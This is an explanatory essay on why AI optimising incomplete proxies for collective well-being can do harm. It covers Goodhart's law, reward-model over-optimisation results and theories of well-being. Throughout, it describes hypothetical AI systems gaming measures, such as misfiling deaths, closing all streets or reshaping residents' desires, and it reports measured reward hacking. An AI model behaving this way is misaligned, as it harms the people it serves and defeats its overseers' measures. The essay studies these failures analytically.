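# Whether AI can understand the well-being of a whole society, and what goes wrong if it cannot

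## The argument that AI without a grasp of collective well-being is dangerous

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would otherwise take human thought, such as translating a letter or planning a delivery route. With many AI systems, a person sets a goal and the system finds a way to reach it. Since at least 1960, scientists have warned that this can go badly when the stated goal leaves out something people value. When a system acts on a whole society, its goal could leave out a great deal, possibly including most of what makes people's lives good.

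*Well-being* is philosophers' term for how well a life goes for the person living it. It includes health, relationships, meaning, freedom and security. *Holistic* well-being means all of these parts together rather than any single indicator. *Collective well-being* is the well-being of a whole population, including how it is distributed and the shared conditions that everyone depends on, such as clean air or working courts.

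### A city that wants no more traffic deaths

Suppose a city asks an AI system to end traffic deaths. Engineers first have to turn that wish into an *objective*, the quantity or description of success that the system uses to choose its actions. They call this work *specification*, and they can do it with a formula, examples, people's feedback or written principles. Here they choose a formula, the number of road deaths the police record each year, which the system should make as low as possible. The system then *optimises*, meaning it searches possible plans for the ones that score best.

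The police count of road deaths is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what residents want. Residents want to stay alive, but they also want to get to work, visit a parent across town and have an ambulance arrive when they call one. These other wants are *omitted attributes*, things that matter to people but don't appear in the formula. Safer junctions and lower speed limits would reduce the count. Closing every street to vehicles would reduce it to zero, and so would telling the police to file road deaths under another heading. The formula ranks both of these plans above a careful redesign that still leaves one death a year. A city councillor would reject them at once because residents need ambulances and misfiling deaths is fraud, but the formula accounts for neither problem.

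In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth grants that people can use proxies to make decisions when the real value is too complicated to measure, as with test scores for education, step counts for health, and GDP for welfare. Neth also distinguishes several ways a proxy can miss its target. A proxy can leave features out, include the right features with the wrong weights, or track a different feature that merely correlates with the one people care about. The police count has two of these faults, because it leaves out ambulances and recorded deaths only correlate with deaths.

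### The argument in four premises

The case for danger generalises from the city to any system with enough freedom of action.

1. A flexible system selects means that nobody listed in advance.
2. Its objective omits part of what matters to people.
3. A strong search exploits the omission, because sacrificing an omitted attribute costs nothing on the objective and often buys a better score.
4. At the scale of a society, the omitted part includes much of well-being, and errors are hard to reverse.

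Therefore the system's solution may be destructive, even though nobody intended harm.

The first premise rests partly on the number of possible action sequences. In *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*, Wolf-Brenner imagines a simulated mouse that learns its way through a maze using only three actions. It can combine them into 59,049 different ten-step sequences, more than any designer will check. According to an essay from the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, programmers also overlook most of the ways to reach a goal because of their biases and mental filters, and a very capable AI may lack those filters.

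This premise was easier to dismiss when AI systems did only short, narrow jobs, but they can now do much longer ones. METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, estimated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete, about half the time, tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. The figure refers to human working time, not the AI's running time, and METR considers its own measurements unreliable above that level. Still, a job that takes a person two working days involves many choices that nobody specified in advance.

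On the second premise, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, judge it impractical, if not impossible, to give a machine a complete specification of anyone's preferences. For a whole society, the omissions can begin before an engineer writes a formula. Berendt (2018), in *AI for the Common Good?!*, examined the ethics codes in which professional bodies and researchers ask that AI benefit everybody. Their wording ranges from "all people" through "as many people as possible" to a request only that the benefits not go to one state or organisation. Berendt found nothing in these principles about how to settle conflicts between people's values, so an engineer who wanted to follow them would still have to decide what to optimise, and for whom.

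The harm an omission does depends on the third premise, and the argument is weaker here than it may look. A weak search that stops once it has found better junctions does not affect the ambulances. A strong search may do no harm either. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that optimising an incomplete objective becomes harmful under certain conditions, but Neth gives cases where the same process leaves people better off than before.

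The fourth premise is that the parts of well-being that belong to a community are the most likely to be left out of an AI's objective, and that some of the resulting harm can't be undone. Designers tend to put into an objective what they can measure. In an example about ranking posts for a website's users, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call advertising revenue straightforward to measure and community well-being "extremely challenging to measure". The city can reopen its streets within a week, but it can't bring back a patient who died waiting for an ambulance, and shops that went bankrupt in the meantime may stay shut.

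The argument requires all four premises to hold at once. A thermostat, for example, has no grasp of well-being but harms nobody, because it can only switch the heating on and off. The conclusion contains the word "may", and none of the premises gives a probability.

### Where the argument came from

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), made most of this argument in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) began with an existing checkers program that learned from its past games and could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. He concluded that machines can exceed their designers' limits, which makes them both effective and dangerous.

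One of Wiener's examples concerns a whole society. Generals might one day use a learning machine to decide when to fire nuclear missiles. It could not learn from real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from a war game, and the game's scoring rules would stand in for everything the country cares about. If the rules were wrong, Wiener thought, the machine might well win on points even if the country did not survive.

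Wiener was just as worried about speed. The owner of an automated bottle factory who sets it to maximum production may go bankrupt making bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. He can switch the factory off, but he lacks the information he needs to know when to do it. Wiener compared this to a patient with sound muscles who can't stand up because he can't sense his body's position. If people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, he wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

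Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, put the idea in mathematical terms in a 2014 remark that Neth quotes. Russell wrote that a system optimising a function of *n* variables, where the objective depends on only *k* < *n* of them, will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, he added, the solution may be highly undesirable.

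In the city, the objective depends only on recorded deaths and omits the number of open streets. Closing a street saves a fraction of a life per year and has no downside in the formula. The same is true of every other street, so the formula gives the system no reason to stop before it has closed them all. Omitted variables are often pushed to extremes in this way, but not always. The ones at risk are those the system can change to get a better score. The colour of the park benches is also missing from the formula, but repainting them saves no lives, so the system has no reason to do it.

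Russell likened this to the Greek myth of King Midas. In his words, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and he starved because his food turned to gold too. He did want gold, but he left out of his wish that he also wanted to eat.

Russell was contributing to an online discussion of *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), an essay that doubted that AI was the danger. Lanier imagines a swarm of cheap assassination drones and argues that it makes no difference whether terrorists or an algorithm send them out. In his view, the device that acts on the physical world does the harm, so society should control the device instead of worrying about the algorithm. This is a fair point about drones, but it applies poorly to a city, where the devices are traffic lights, budgets and building permits, which nobody can ban. There, the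 harm depends on what somebody is using them to achieve.

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) uses the term "perverse instantiation" for cases where an AI satisfies the criteria of its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the programmers who set it. In his example, an AI with the goal of making people smile paralyses their facial muscles into a permanent grin. Bostrom also considers a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness and must find a formula that scores every outcome by how much happiness it contains. He adds that similar issues would arise with justice, freedom, human rights, democracy or ecological balance, which make up a good part of collective well-being.

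Wolf-Brenner describes an AI with a social goal, which reduces deaths in childbirth by sterilising all men, and then objects to Bostrom's definition. People use AI precisely because it finds solutions they had not thought of. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that it had calculated a human player would have a one in 10,000 chance of making. None of its designers intended that move, but nobody objected to it. If every unforeseen method violates the designers' intentions, Bostrom's definition covers successes as well as disasters.

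The objection is correct about the definition, but it does not undermine the argument. Mass sterilisation destroys something that people value and the objective omitted, whereas AlphaGo's move harmed nothing that the rules of Go omitted. A solution should therefore be judged by whether it damages an omitted attribute, not by whether anybody foresaw it. For this reason, the four premises use the word "omits" and do not rely on intentions.

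Later versions of the argument are mostly written for a wider public. The Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes AI built to do harm, such as autonomous weapons, from AI that pursues a beneficial goal by destructive means. Its examples of the second kind are a car that takes a passenger to the airport as fast as possible, "chased by helicopters and covered in vomit", and a climate-engineering project that wrecks ecosystems as a side effect. It attributes the danger to the AI's competence rather than to malice. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) extends the argument to AI agents with social goals. An agent assigned to solve climate change could decide to reduce the human population, and one assigned to eliminate poverty might redefine poverty.

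These thought experiments show that the best solution to an objective can be monstrous, but they offer no evidence that any particular system would carry out such a solution. A current language model has been trained on a great deal of writing about poverty and may well recognise that nobody who wants to end poverty wants the word redefined. Whether recognising this would make the model behave any better is a separate dispute.

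### Three failures under one name

The phrase "AI that does not understand well-being" can refer to quite different faults.

A system may not represent well-being at all. If the city's software holds only crash records, it has no variable for loneliness, and its search for a plan cannot take into account whether thousands of people would be left stuck at home.

A system may also represent well-being wrongly. Suppose the engineers notice the problem and add average journey time as a measure of how easily residents get around. The average can improve because drivers on the ring road go faster, even though a woman without a car loses the only bus to her sister's house. The software now has a measure of her freedom of movement, but it wrongly shows an improvement.

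A system may also represent well-being correctly but choose its actions by some other criterion. A language model could write an accurate and even moving page about what losing that bus means to her, but the page won't affect the street plan if the part of the system that draws it up still minimises recorded deaths.

Each fault needs a different repair. Missing information requires new data, and a mistaken measure requires better theory and better surveys. Neither helps if a system's knowledge has no influence on what it does. In that case, somebody has to change the system's objective or the way it uses its knowledge. The faults also need different tests. An examiner can find gaps and errors by asking a model questions about people's lives, but a model could answer every question perfectly and still close the streets. The examiner can find that fault only by watching what the model does.

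A powerful system may need to understand collective well-being to act well on a society. But the four premises can still hold for a system that has this understanding, so the argument can apply to that system too.

For the city's plan to take account of the woman's bus, someone has to define well-being so that losing her visits counts as a loss, measure it so that the loss appears, and combine that loss with what happens to everyone else, including the people the plan keeps alive. An AI model has to represent the result, engineers have to turn that into a goal, and the system has to act on the goal. Her loss can be left out at any of these steps.

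## How optimising a partial measure turns destructive

The city's system closes streets because each closure improves its score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modelled this kind of trade-off mathematically to prove when an incomplete objective does harm.

### A budget that every good has to share

In the model, a list of numbers describes the state of the world. Each number measures one *attribute*, something people care about and would always like more of. A *utility function* combines all the attributes into a single number for how good the state is, and a *proxy utility function* does the same with only some of them. People can't have unlimited amounts of everything, so a constraint determines which states are possible. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The only assumptions about how the system searches are that it changes the world gradually, stays within the constraint, and eventually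 makes the proxy utility as high as possible.

The first theorem is that if the system settles in some final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. If an omitted attribute, such as quiet at night, were still above its floor, the system could reduce it a little without changing the proxy score. Because every attribute uses up part of the shared budget, the reduction would free some of it. Spending that on an attribute the proxy does include would raise the score, so the system would not have settled in that state.

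The proof assumes that having less of one thing always leaves more for another. That is plausible for public money or the hours in a day, but some parts of collective well-being save at least as much money as they cost, and the theorem doesn't cover those. If neighbours who trust each other need fewer police, for example, destroying their trust costs the city money, so a system set to save money does better by protecting that trust.

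Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with the example of a website that ranks posts. The website has four attributes: advertising revenue (A), the quality of users' engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and community well-being (D). Utility is A + B + C + D. The constraint A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100 represents users' limited attention and the limited room on the screen. The designers tell the system to maximise A + B.

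Suppose, for illustration, that A and B start at 2, C and D start at 6, and none of them can go below zero. If the system treats A and B alike, and C and D alike, it can pass through these states:

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and community well-being, each | Proxy score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 3.7 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
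| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At the start the squares add up to only 80, which is below the constraint's limit, so revenue and engagement can grow for a while without reducing diversity or community well-being. After that, the system has to reduce diversity and well-being to raise revenue and engagement further. This trade increases utility at first, because each extra unit of an attribute uses up more of the limit than the last, and the site has more diversity and well-being than revenue and engagement. When all four attributes reach 5, utility is 20, the highest the constraint allows. The incomplete proxy has brought the site to its best possible state, and the designers could switch the system off at that point without losing any utility. If they leave it running, the proxy score keeps rising while utility falls. In the last step, the system gives up a full point each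 of diversity and community well-being to raise the proxy score by 0.14.

The website ends up somewhat worse off than it began. The second theorem gives conditions under which the harm has no limit. For every level of utility, however low, the set of feasible states at least that good must be *compact*, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either infeasible or worse than that level. Then, for any incomplete proxy, any attribute it omits and any chosen level of utility, there is a floor for that attribute low enough that full optimisation ends below the chosen level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, so compactness is both necessary and sufficient for this guarantee.

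The proof builds on the first one. A state is acceptable if it is at or above the chosen level. Compactness guarantees that, among the acceptable states, one has the highest proxy score. From that state, the system can reduce an omitted attribute a little further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy score above that of every acceptable state. A system that gets close enough to the maximum score must therefore be in an unacceptable state.

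Compactness follows from diminishing returns, given some technical assumptions. The more people have of an attribute, the less utility they get from spending another unit of the budget on it, until the return approaches zero.

### Why the floor and the starting point matter

Neth accepts the first theorem but has two objections to using the second as an account of when proxies fail. One is that the second theorem needs a low floor, and the real floor may not be low. Neth's example has two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y), each with a floor of zero. True utility is x + y, and the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state the constraint allows has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. A system that maximises happiness alone ends with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty.

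Whether that is a disaster depends on the starting point. From (3, 3), utility falls from 6 to 4.25. From (2, 2), where people had little beauty to lose, it rises from 4 to 4.25, so they are slightly better off than if nobody had built the system. The compactness condition holds in both cases because it depends only on the constraint and the utility function.

Neth also objects that the condition excludes any utility function with a worst possible value. Suppose nothing can be worse than −100. Then every affordable state is at least that good, and the set of affordable states stretches downwards without end (the theorem's condition ignores the floors), so it isn't compact. Yet it seems reasonable to think that things can only get so bad. Neth also shows that the exclusion has little to do with whether the proxy does harm. If x + y in the same example is passed through an S-shaped function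 whose values lie between 0 and 1, the ranking of states stays the same, and maximising happiness still leads from (3, 3) to a worse state. But compactness now fails, so the theorem no longer applies.

Neth replaces compactness with two conditions that depend on how much the omitted features matter. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its floor. By the first theorem, optimising the proxy pushes all the omitted features to their floors, so the result falls short of the best feasible state, though it may still be better than today's. The stronger condition, *Actual Balance*, holds if some omitted feature is above its floor today and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today's. Optimising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The start at (3, 3) meets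 this condition because no affordable state without beauty has a utility above 4.25, but the start at (2, 2) does not.

For a society, Actual Balance holds if people now enjoy something that the objective leaves out and whose complete loss nothing else could make up for. Many people would say this of their freedom or their friendships. The condition's only assumption about utility is that some states are better than others. Nobody has to measure how much better, or even be able to compare every pair. Compactness requires a numerical scale, which is much harder to defend for the well-being of a whole population.

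Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary, as the website example shows. The site starts with a utility of 16. If community well-being fell to zero, the other three attributes could rise to 5.8 each, for a total of 17.3. Losing well-being alone, or diversity alone, therefore need not leave the site worse off. Neither attribute meets Neth's condition, yet the system does harm because it destroys both. Someone who checked the omitted attributes one at a time would miss this harm.

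These results all describe where optimisation ends, not how fast it gets there. Neth points out that any claim about speed requires further assumptions about the search. In the website example, most of the early steps are improvements, which is why remedies such as stopping early or changing the proxy are worth considering.

### Proxies that are almost right

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) examine whether an objective with only tiny errors would be safe. In their model, researchers train a powerful agent, check that its values are close enough to human values, and then let it optimise the world. Human values are a function *f* that gives each state of the world a number, and the agent's values are another function *g*. They call any *g* that passes the researchers' check a *proxy*.

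They define optimisation as shifting probability towards states that the proxy *g* rates highly. As the agent's power increases, probability concentrates on states whose *g* score is near the maximum. A proxy is *catastrophic* if, in the limit of unlimited power, expected human value falls to the lowest level that any state has. This must happen for every way of optimising and every initial distribution that gives all states some chance. They define partial catastrophe as human value ending at or below some chosen level.

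Their simplest theorem concerns a world with a finite number of states, each worth between 0 and 1. The researchers' check limits the share of states on which *f* and *g* disagree. If people consider some states better than others but none perfect, a catastrophic proxy can pass the check as soon as the check allows one wrong state. The proof constructs such a proxy by giving the worst state a value of 1 and leaving all other values unchanged. Since no other state has a value of 1, a powerful enough optimiser reaches that worst state.

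Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach.

| What the trains do | Human value | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three of the four states. One way to model an optimiser of power *k* is to multiply each state's probability by e^(k·g) and then rescale the probabilities so that they sum to 1. If all four outcomes start out equally likely, the crash has a probability of 25% when *k* is 0, about 70% when *k* is 10, and more than 99% when *k* is 50. A weak optimiser spreads probability across the outcomes it rates highly, most of which are fine, while a strong one puts nearly all of it on the crash, the one state the agent gets wrong. A junction with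 20 switches has more than a million settings, and a check that rules out every catastrophic proxy would have to reject any proxy with an error in even one of them.

The result is less bleak if people rate some states as perfect and their ratings take at least three different values. A catastrophic proxy must then misrate every perfect state and at least one other state, because if it rated even one perfect state correctly, the optimiser could choose that state and the outcome would be good.

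A second theorem replaces the finite list with a continuous world, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. The check now lets the proxy differ slightly from human values everywhere, and by more only in a small fraction of cases. However strict the check is, a catastrophic proxy can still pass. The proof constructs one by taking human values and adding a spike at the worst state, so thin that random sampling would almost never hit it.

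The third result is the most relevant to collective well-being, because the agent values increases in every attribute that people care about and differs from them only in the rates at which it trades one attribute for another. Cross and colleagues show that if people give a low value to some state on the *Pareto frontier*, where no attribute can rise unless another falls, then some proxy of this kind leads to that state. Their example is an agent that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With the wrong weights, it buys the cheapest ingredients and serves as many meals as possible to people who hate them. Listing every part of well-being would therefore not be enough to make an objective safe. It would at least keep the agent on the frontier, so the agent wouldn't sacrifice satisfaction without serving more meals.

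These theorems prove that bad proxies exist, but not that training would ever produce one. The railway agent rates every outcome correctly except a collision, which it rates above all the others. It is hard to see how an agent would learn exactly that error from examples. Cross and colleagues themselves call the proxy with the spike "not particularly natural", and they expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned under a strict check. Estimating the likelihood of a catastrophe would require a probability distribution over the values that training produces. Evidence that trained models favour simple functions might supply one, but what counts as simple depends on the language used to describe the functions. Cross and colleagues conclude that designers should also limit the optimisation itself, for example with *quantilizers*, which choose an action at random from the best-scoring share.

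According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a model in which an agent that optimises over a large set of outcomes does catastrophically badly with high probability. A step in the proof treats the true values of different outcomes as independent draws, so learning that one outcome is bad gives the agent no information about the others. Human values have far more structure than that, and a learner can use it. The result shows that catastrophe is likely when a proxy carries too little information about a large world, but it doesn't establish how much information today's training provides.

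### Four ways a measure and a goal come apart

The way a proxy is wrong also affects how likely it is to fail. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's law now refers to the general tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it.

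The *regressional* variant occurs when the measure is an imperfect guide to the goal, for instance because it contains noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is rarely the best player. Similarly, if a council tries fifty youth programmes and expands the one with the best survey results, the winner was probably lucky as well as good. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calculates how much of the winner's lead over the average programme is real. When quality and noise are independent and both follow a bell curve, the real share is, on average, the variance of quality divided by the total variance. If luck varies as much as quality does, half of the lead is real. The programme will probably do worse than its survey results suggested, but it should still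 be better than one chosen at random.

That reassurance depends on very large errors being extremely rare. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimising the measure too far does not help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the measure and the goal. If very large errors are more common, the highest-scoring programme may rank first only because of such an error, and the harder the council searches for high scores, the more of these errors it will find.

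In the *extremal* variant, the measure tracks the goal over the usual range but not outside it. A city that has tried speed limits of 50, 40 and 30 kilometres per hour may have found the lower limit better each time, but a limit of zero would stop ambulances. *Embedded Agency* describes this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one. A statistician can correct for ordinary noise by discounting high scores, but data from the usual range may not show that the measure fails outside it.

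The *causal* variant comes from mistaking a correlation for a cause. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes it as a case where changing the measure may have no effect on the goal. Suppose towns with many choirs also have more trusting residents, because people who stay in one place for years both join choirs and get to know their neighbours. If a government pays for choirs in a town where most people move away within a year, more people may sing without trust increasing.

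Finally, in the *adversarial* variant, somebody games the measure. A police force whose funding depends on the number of road deaths has a reason to classify some of them as something else. An AI system can also game the measure if it is capable enough to find out how its score is calculated and influence that score.

A social measure can suffer from several of these problems at once. The city's count of road deaths is noisy from year to year, at the extremes it stops reflecting how good the streets are, and it gives the police a motive to misreport. More data would fix the noise but not the other two problems.

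### Over-optimisation in language models

Researchers can measure the effect in language models trained in the ordinary way, without constructing a bad proxy on purpose. Many of these models are trained with *preference learning*, usually reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Engineers then adjust the language model to get high scores from the reward model, which serves as a proxy for human judgement.

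Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, studied what happens to the true quality of answers as the proxy score rises. Asking people to rate enough answers would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Then they optimised language models against the smaller reward models and checked the results with the gold one.

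They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the distribution of answers had moved from where it started, using a standard statistical measure called the KL divergence. With *d* as the square root of that divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

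- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β the damage that accumulates with distance. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score rises until *d* reaches α/2β, and by twice that distance the gain is gone. Gao and colleagues found this formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it also predicted results well for *n* up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. Training on more comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models learned almost nothing.

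Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. Ordinary noise alone would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but would never make it fall. It did fall, probably because optimisation produced answers unlike any the reward model had seen in training. For example, a reward model trained on answers of moderate length may learn that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They compare this to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which the proxy also leaves out something relevant.

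One result suggests that greater capability does not always make the problem worse. When Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the larger one gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. They compared only two sizes, and both models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for systems that can.

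Some newer training methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly on people's comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu, Park and colleagues (2024) found that these methods have the same problem. They measured quality by GPT-4's judgements, and the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted their results. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse. A survey of later work, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports that the pattern is "remarkably consistent across different alignment methods and model sizes".

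In the most recent measurement, from September 2026, Aouad and colleagues tested how far more data can help. They repeated the earlier design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons, *M*, from 600 to 300,000. For each trained proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that any amount of best-of-n optimisation produced. That peak grew extremely slowly, roughly in line with √(log M). Increasing *M* 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by about 40%. Doubling it from its value at 600 would take about 130 billion comparisons.

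The curve's exact shape is less certain than its slow growth. For the smallest proxy, log *M* fitted almost as well as the square root of log *M* (it explained 99.0% of the variation, against 99.2%), and with noisy labels it fitted marginally better. But growth in proportion to *M*, or to the square root of *M*, fitted much worse in every setting tested. The paper's theory explains the slow growth by treating optimisation as picking the best item from a random collection with the help of comparisons. The best of a thousand random draws is only a little better than the best of a hundred. The theory also implies that the safe amount of optimisation, measured by the KL divergence, grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so collecting ten times as much data doesn't make it safe to optimise ten times as hard.

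Stopping at these peaks would be harder in practice, because Aouad and colleagues located them using the gold score, which a developer doesn't have. Someone who can see only the proxy score sees it keep rising past the peak, as the website's designers did.

The experiments show that ordinary training does produce proxies that fail when optimised hard, which the fragility theorems could not show. The damage in the experiments was worse answers, not a catastrophe. The best-of-n formula implies unlimited loss at unlimited distance, but nobody has measured anywhere near that far. The experiments also used a model's verdicts, rather than human judges, to represent what people want, so the curves measure only the gap between the proxy and those verdicts. Gao and colleagues point to a further gap between the labels people give and what they actually intend, as when a labeller picks an answer that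 only looks right. A reward model that predicted its labellers perfectly would still repeat every mistake they made about what was good for them.

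## Defining and measuring well-being

Judging that a labeller was wrong about what was good for her requires an account of what makes a life go well. Philosophers have three main accounts, and each has a standard counterexample. A person who accepts one of these accounts can make an exception when it implies something absurd, but a machine that optimises it literally has no reason to do so.

### Pleasure, desires and a list of goods

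*Hedonism* is the view that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and is free of suffering. Robert Nozick's counterexample, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is the *experience machine*. Someone who plugs into it floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain and believes that she is writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do these things, not just feel as if they are. If they are right to refuse, how well a life goes depends on something besides experience.

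Some hedonists reply that people refuse only because they prefer the life they already have. Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by asking students to imagine that they had been in such a machine all along and to say whether they would unplug. When he gave no details of the life outside, nearly half chose to stay. Attachment to the familiar therefore seems to explain part of the refusal, but about half of the students would still have left the life they knew in order to live in reality.

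A system designed only to maximise pleasure would build the machine or look for something cheaper. The woman in the city is unhappy because she no longer has a bus to her sister's house. The system could restore the bus, but a drug that stopped her minding the loss might cost less and give her more pleasure.

*Desire theories* hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. They explain why people refuse the machine, since most people want real friends, not the illusion of them. They also suit anyone who works with data, because people's choices are evidence of their desires, and preference learning relies on that evidence. The usual counterexample, from the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Jon Elster, is that people adapt their desires to deprivation. A woman whose family has never let her leave the village alone may stop wanting to travel, and so have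 everything she wants despite having very little.

A common fix is to count only the desires she would have if she were well informed and had grown up free. This gives a better answer in her case, but nobody can observe those desires. Deprivation shaped her actual choices, so a system trained on them would learn the desires she adapted to it.

An AI that optimises for satisfied desires can raise its score by giving people what they want or, often more easily, by getting them to want what they have. For example, a city's AI system could cut bus services so gradually that residents stopped wanting to visit anyone across town. It would then record few unsatisfied desires.

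*Objective-list theories* hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Typical lists include health, knowledge, friendship and freedom. The village woman lacks several of these, so the theories explain what is wrong with her life. They have difficulty with people who reject an item on the list, such as a hermit who chooses to live without friends or a patient who refuses a blood transfusion for religious reasons. It's hard to believe that forcing company on the hermit would make her life better, even though it would raise her score.

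Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum answer this by listing what people are *able* to do and be. A person who is fasting and a person who is starving both go without food, but only the first could eat. On this view, the hermit lacks nothing as long as she could have friends if she changed her mind. This is a good answer, but it makes well-being harder to measure, because researchers can count the friends people have more easily than the friends they could have had.

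A system that literally maximised a list of achievements, such as health and social contact, would enrol a hermit in a club and keep climbers off dangerous mountains. Adding freedom to the list would help only if freedom had enough weight. Otherwise the system would still trade some freedom for a large enough gain in health.

In everyday cases the three accounts mostly lead to the same judgment. If the woman gets her bus back, she is happier, she has what she wants, and she keeps a close relationship. The accounts lead to different judgments about a city of contented, sedated people who want nothing. As in the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, the problem appears outside the usual range of cases. Ordinary data therefore can't show which account a system ought to follow. The choice matters much more for a system that can reach extreme states than for a council choosing between two bus routes.

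### How governments put a number on it

Statisticians mostly avoid the philosophical choice by asking people about their own lives. The most common question is how satisfied a person is with life overall, from 0 ("not at all satisfied") to 10 ("completely satisfied"). By 2023, close to 90% of OECD members, which are mostly rich countries, had put such a question in national household surveys, and more than 80% asked it every year, according to the OECD's guidance for statistics offices, *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025).

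The OECD guidance divides *subjective well-being*, the ways people experience and evaluate their lives, into three components. *Life evaluation* is a person's considered judgement of their life, such as how satisfied they are with it. *Affect* is how they feel at a particular time, and *eudaimonia* is their sense that they are living well and that what they do is worthwhile. Affect is close to what hedonists care about, and parts of eudaimonia, such as autonomy and personal growth, could come from an objective list. In the 2025 edition, the OECD shortened the core set of questions it wants every country to ask. The set now covers life satisfaction, the sense that one's activities are worthwhile, and pain.

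The OECD tells interviewers to ask about well-being near the start of a survey, and never straight after questions about income, politics or discrimination, which can easily influence the answers. One member of a household should not answer for another, and a survey needs at least 2,000 respondents, preferably 5,000. The OECD also wants statisticians to report the share of people below a threshold as well as the average, since the average can rise while the people at the bottom are no better off.

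The Global Flourishing Study measures well-being more broadly. Tyler VanderWeele and colleagues, who published its first results in 2025, surveyed more than 200,000 people in 22 countries and plan to survey them again every year. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) lists the study's six domains as happiness and life satisfaction, physical and mental health, a sense of purpose, character, relationships, and financial security. The study treats the first five as good in themselves and financial security as a means of sustaining them. Surveys rarely measure character. Because this one does, someone who is contented but treats others badly can score lower than someone who is contented and kind, if they answer honestly.

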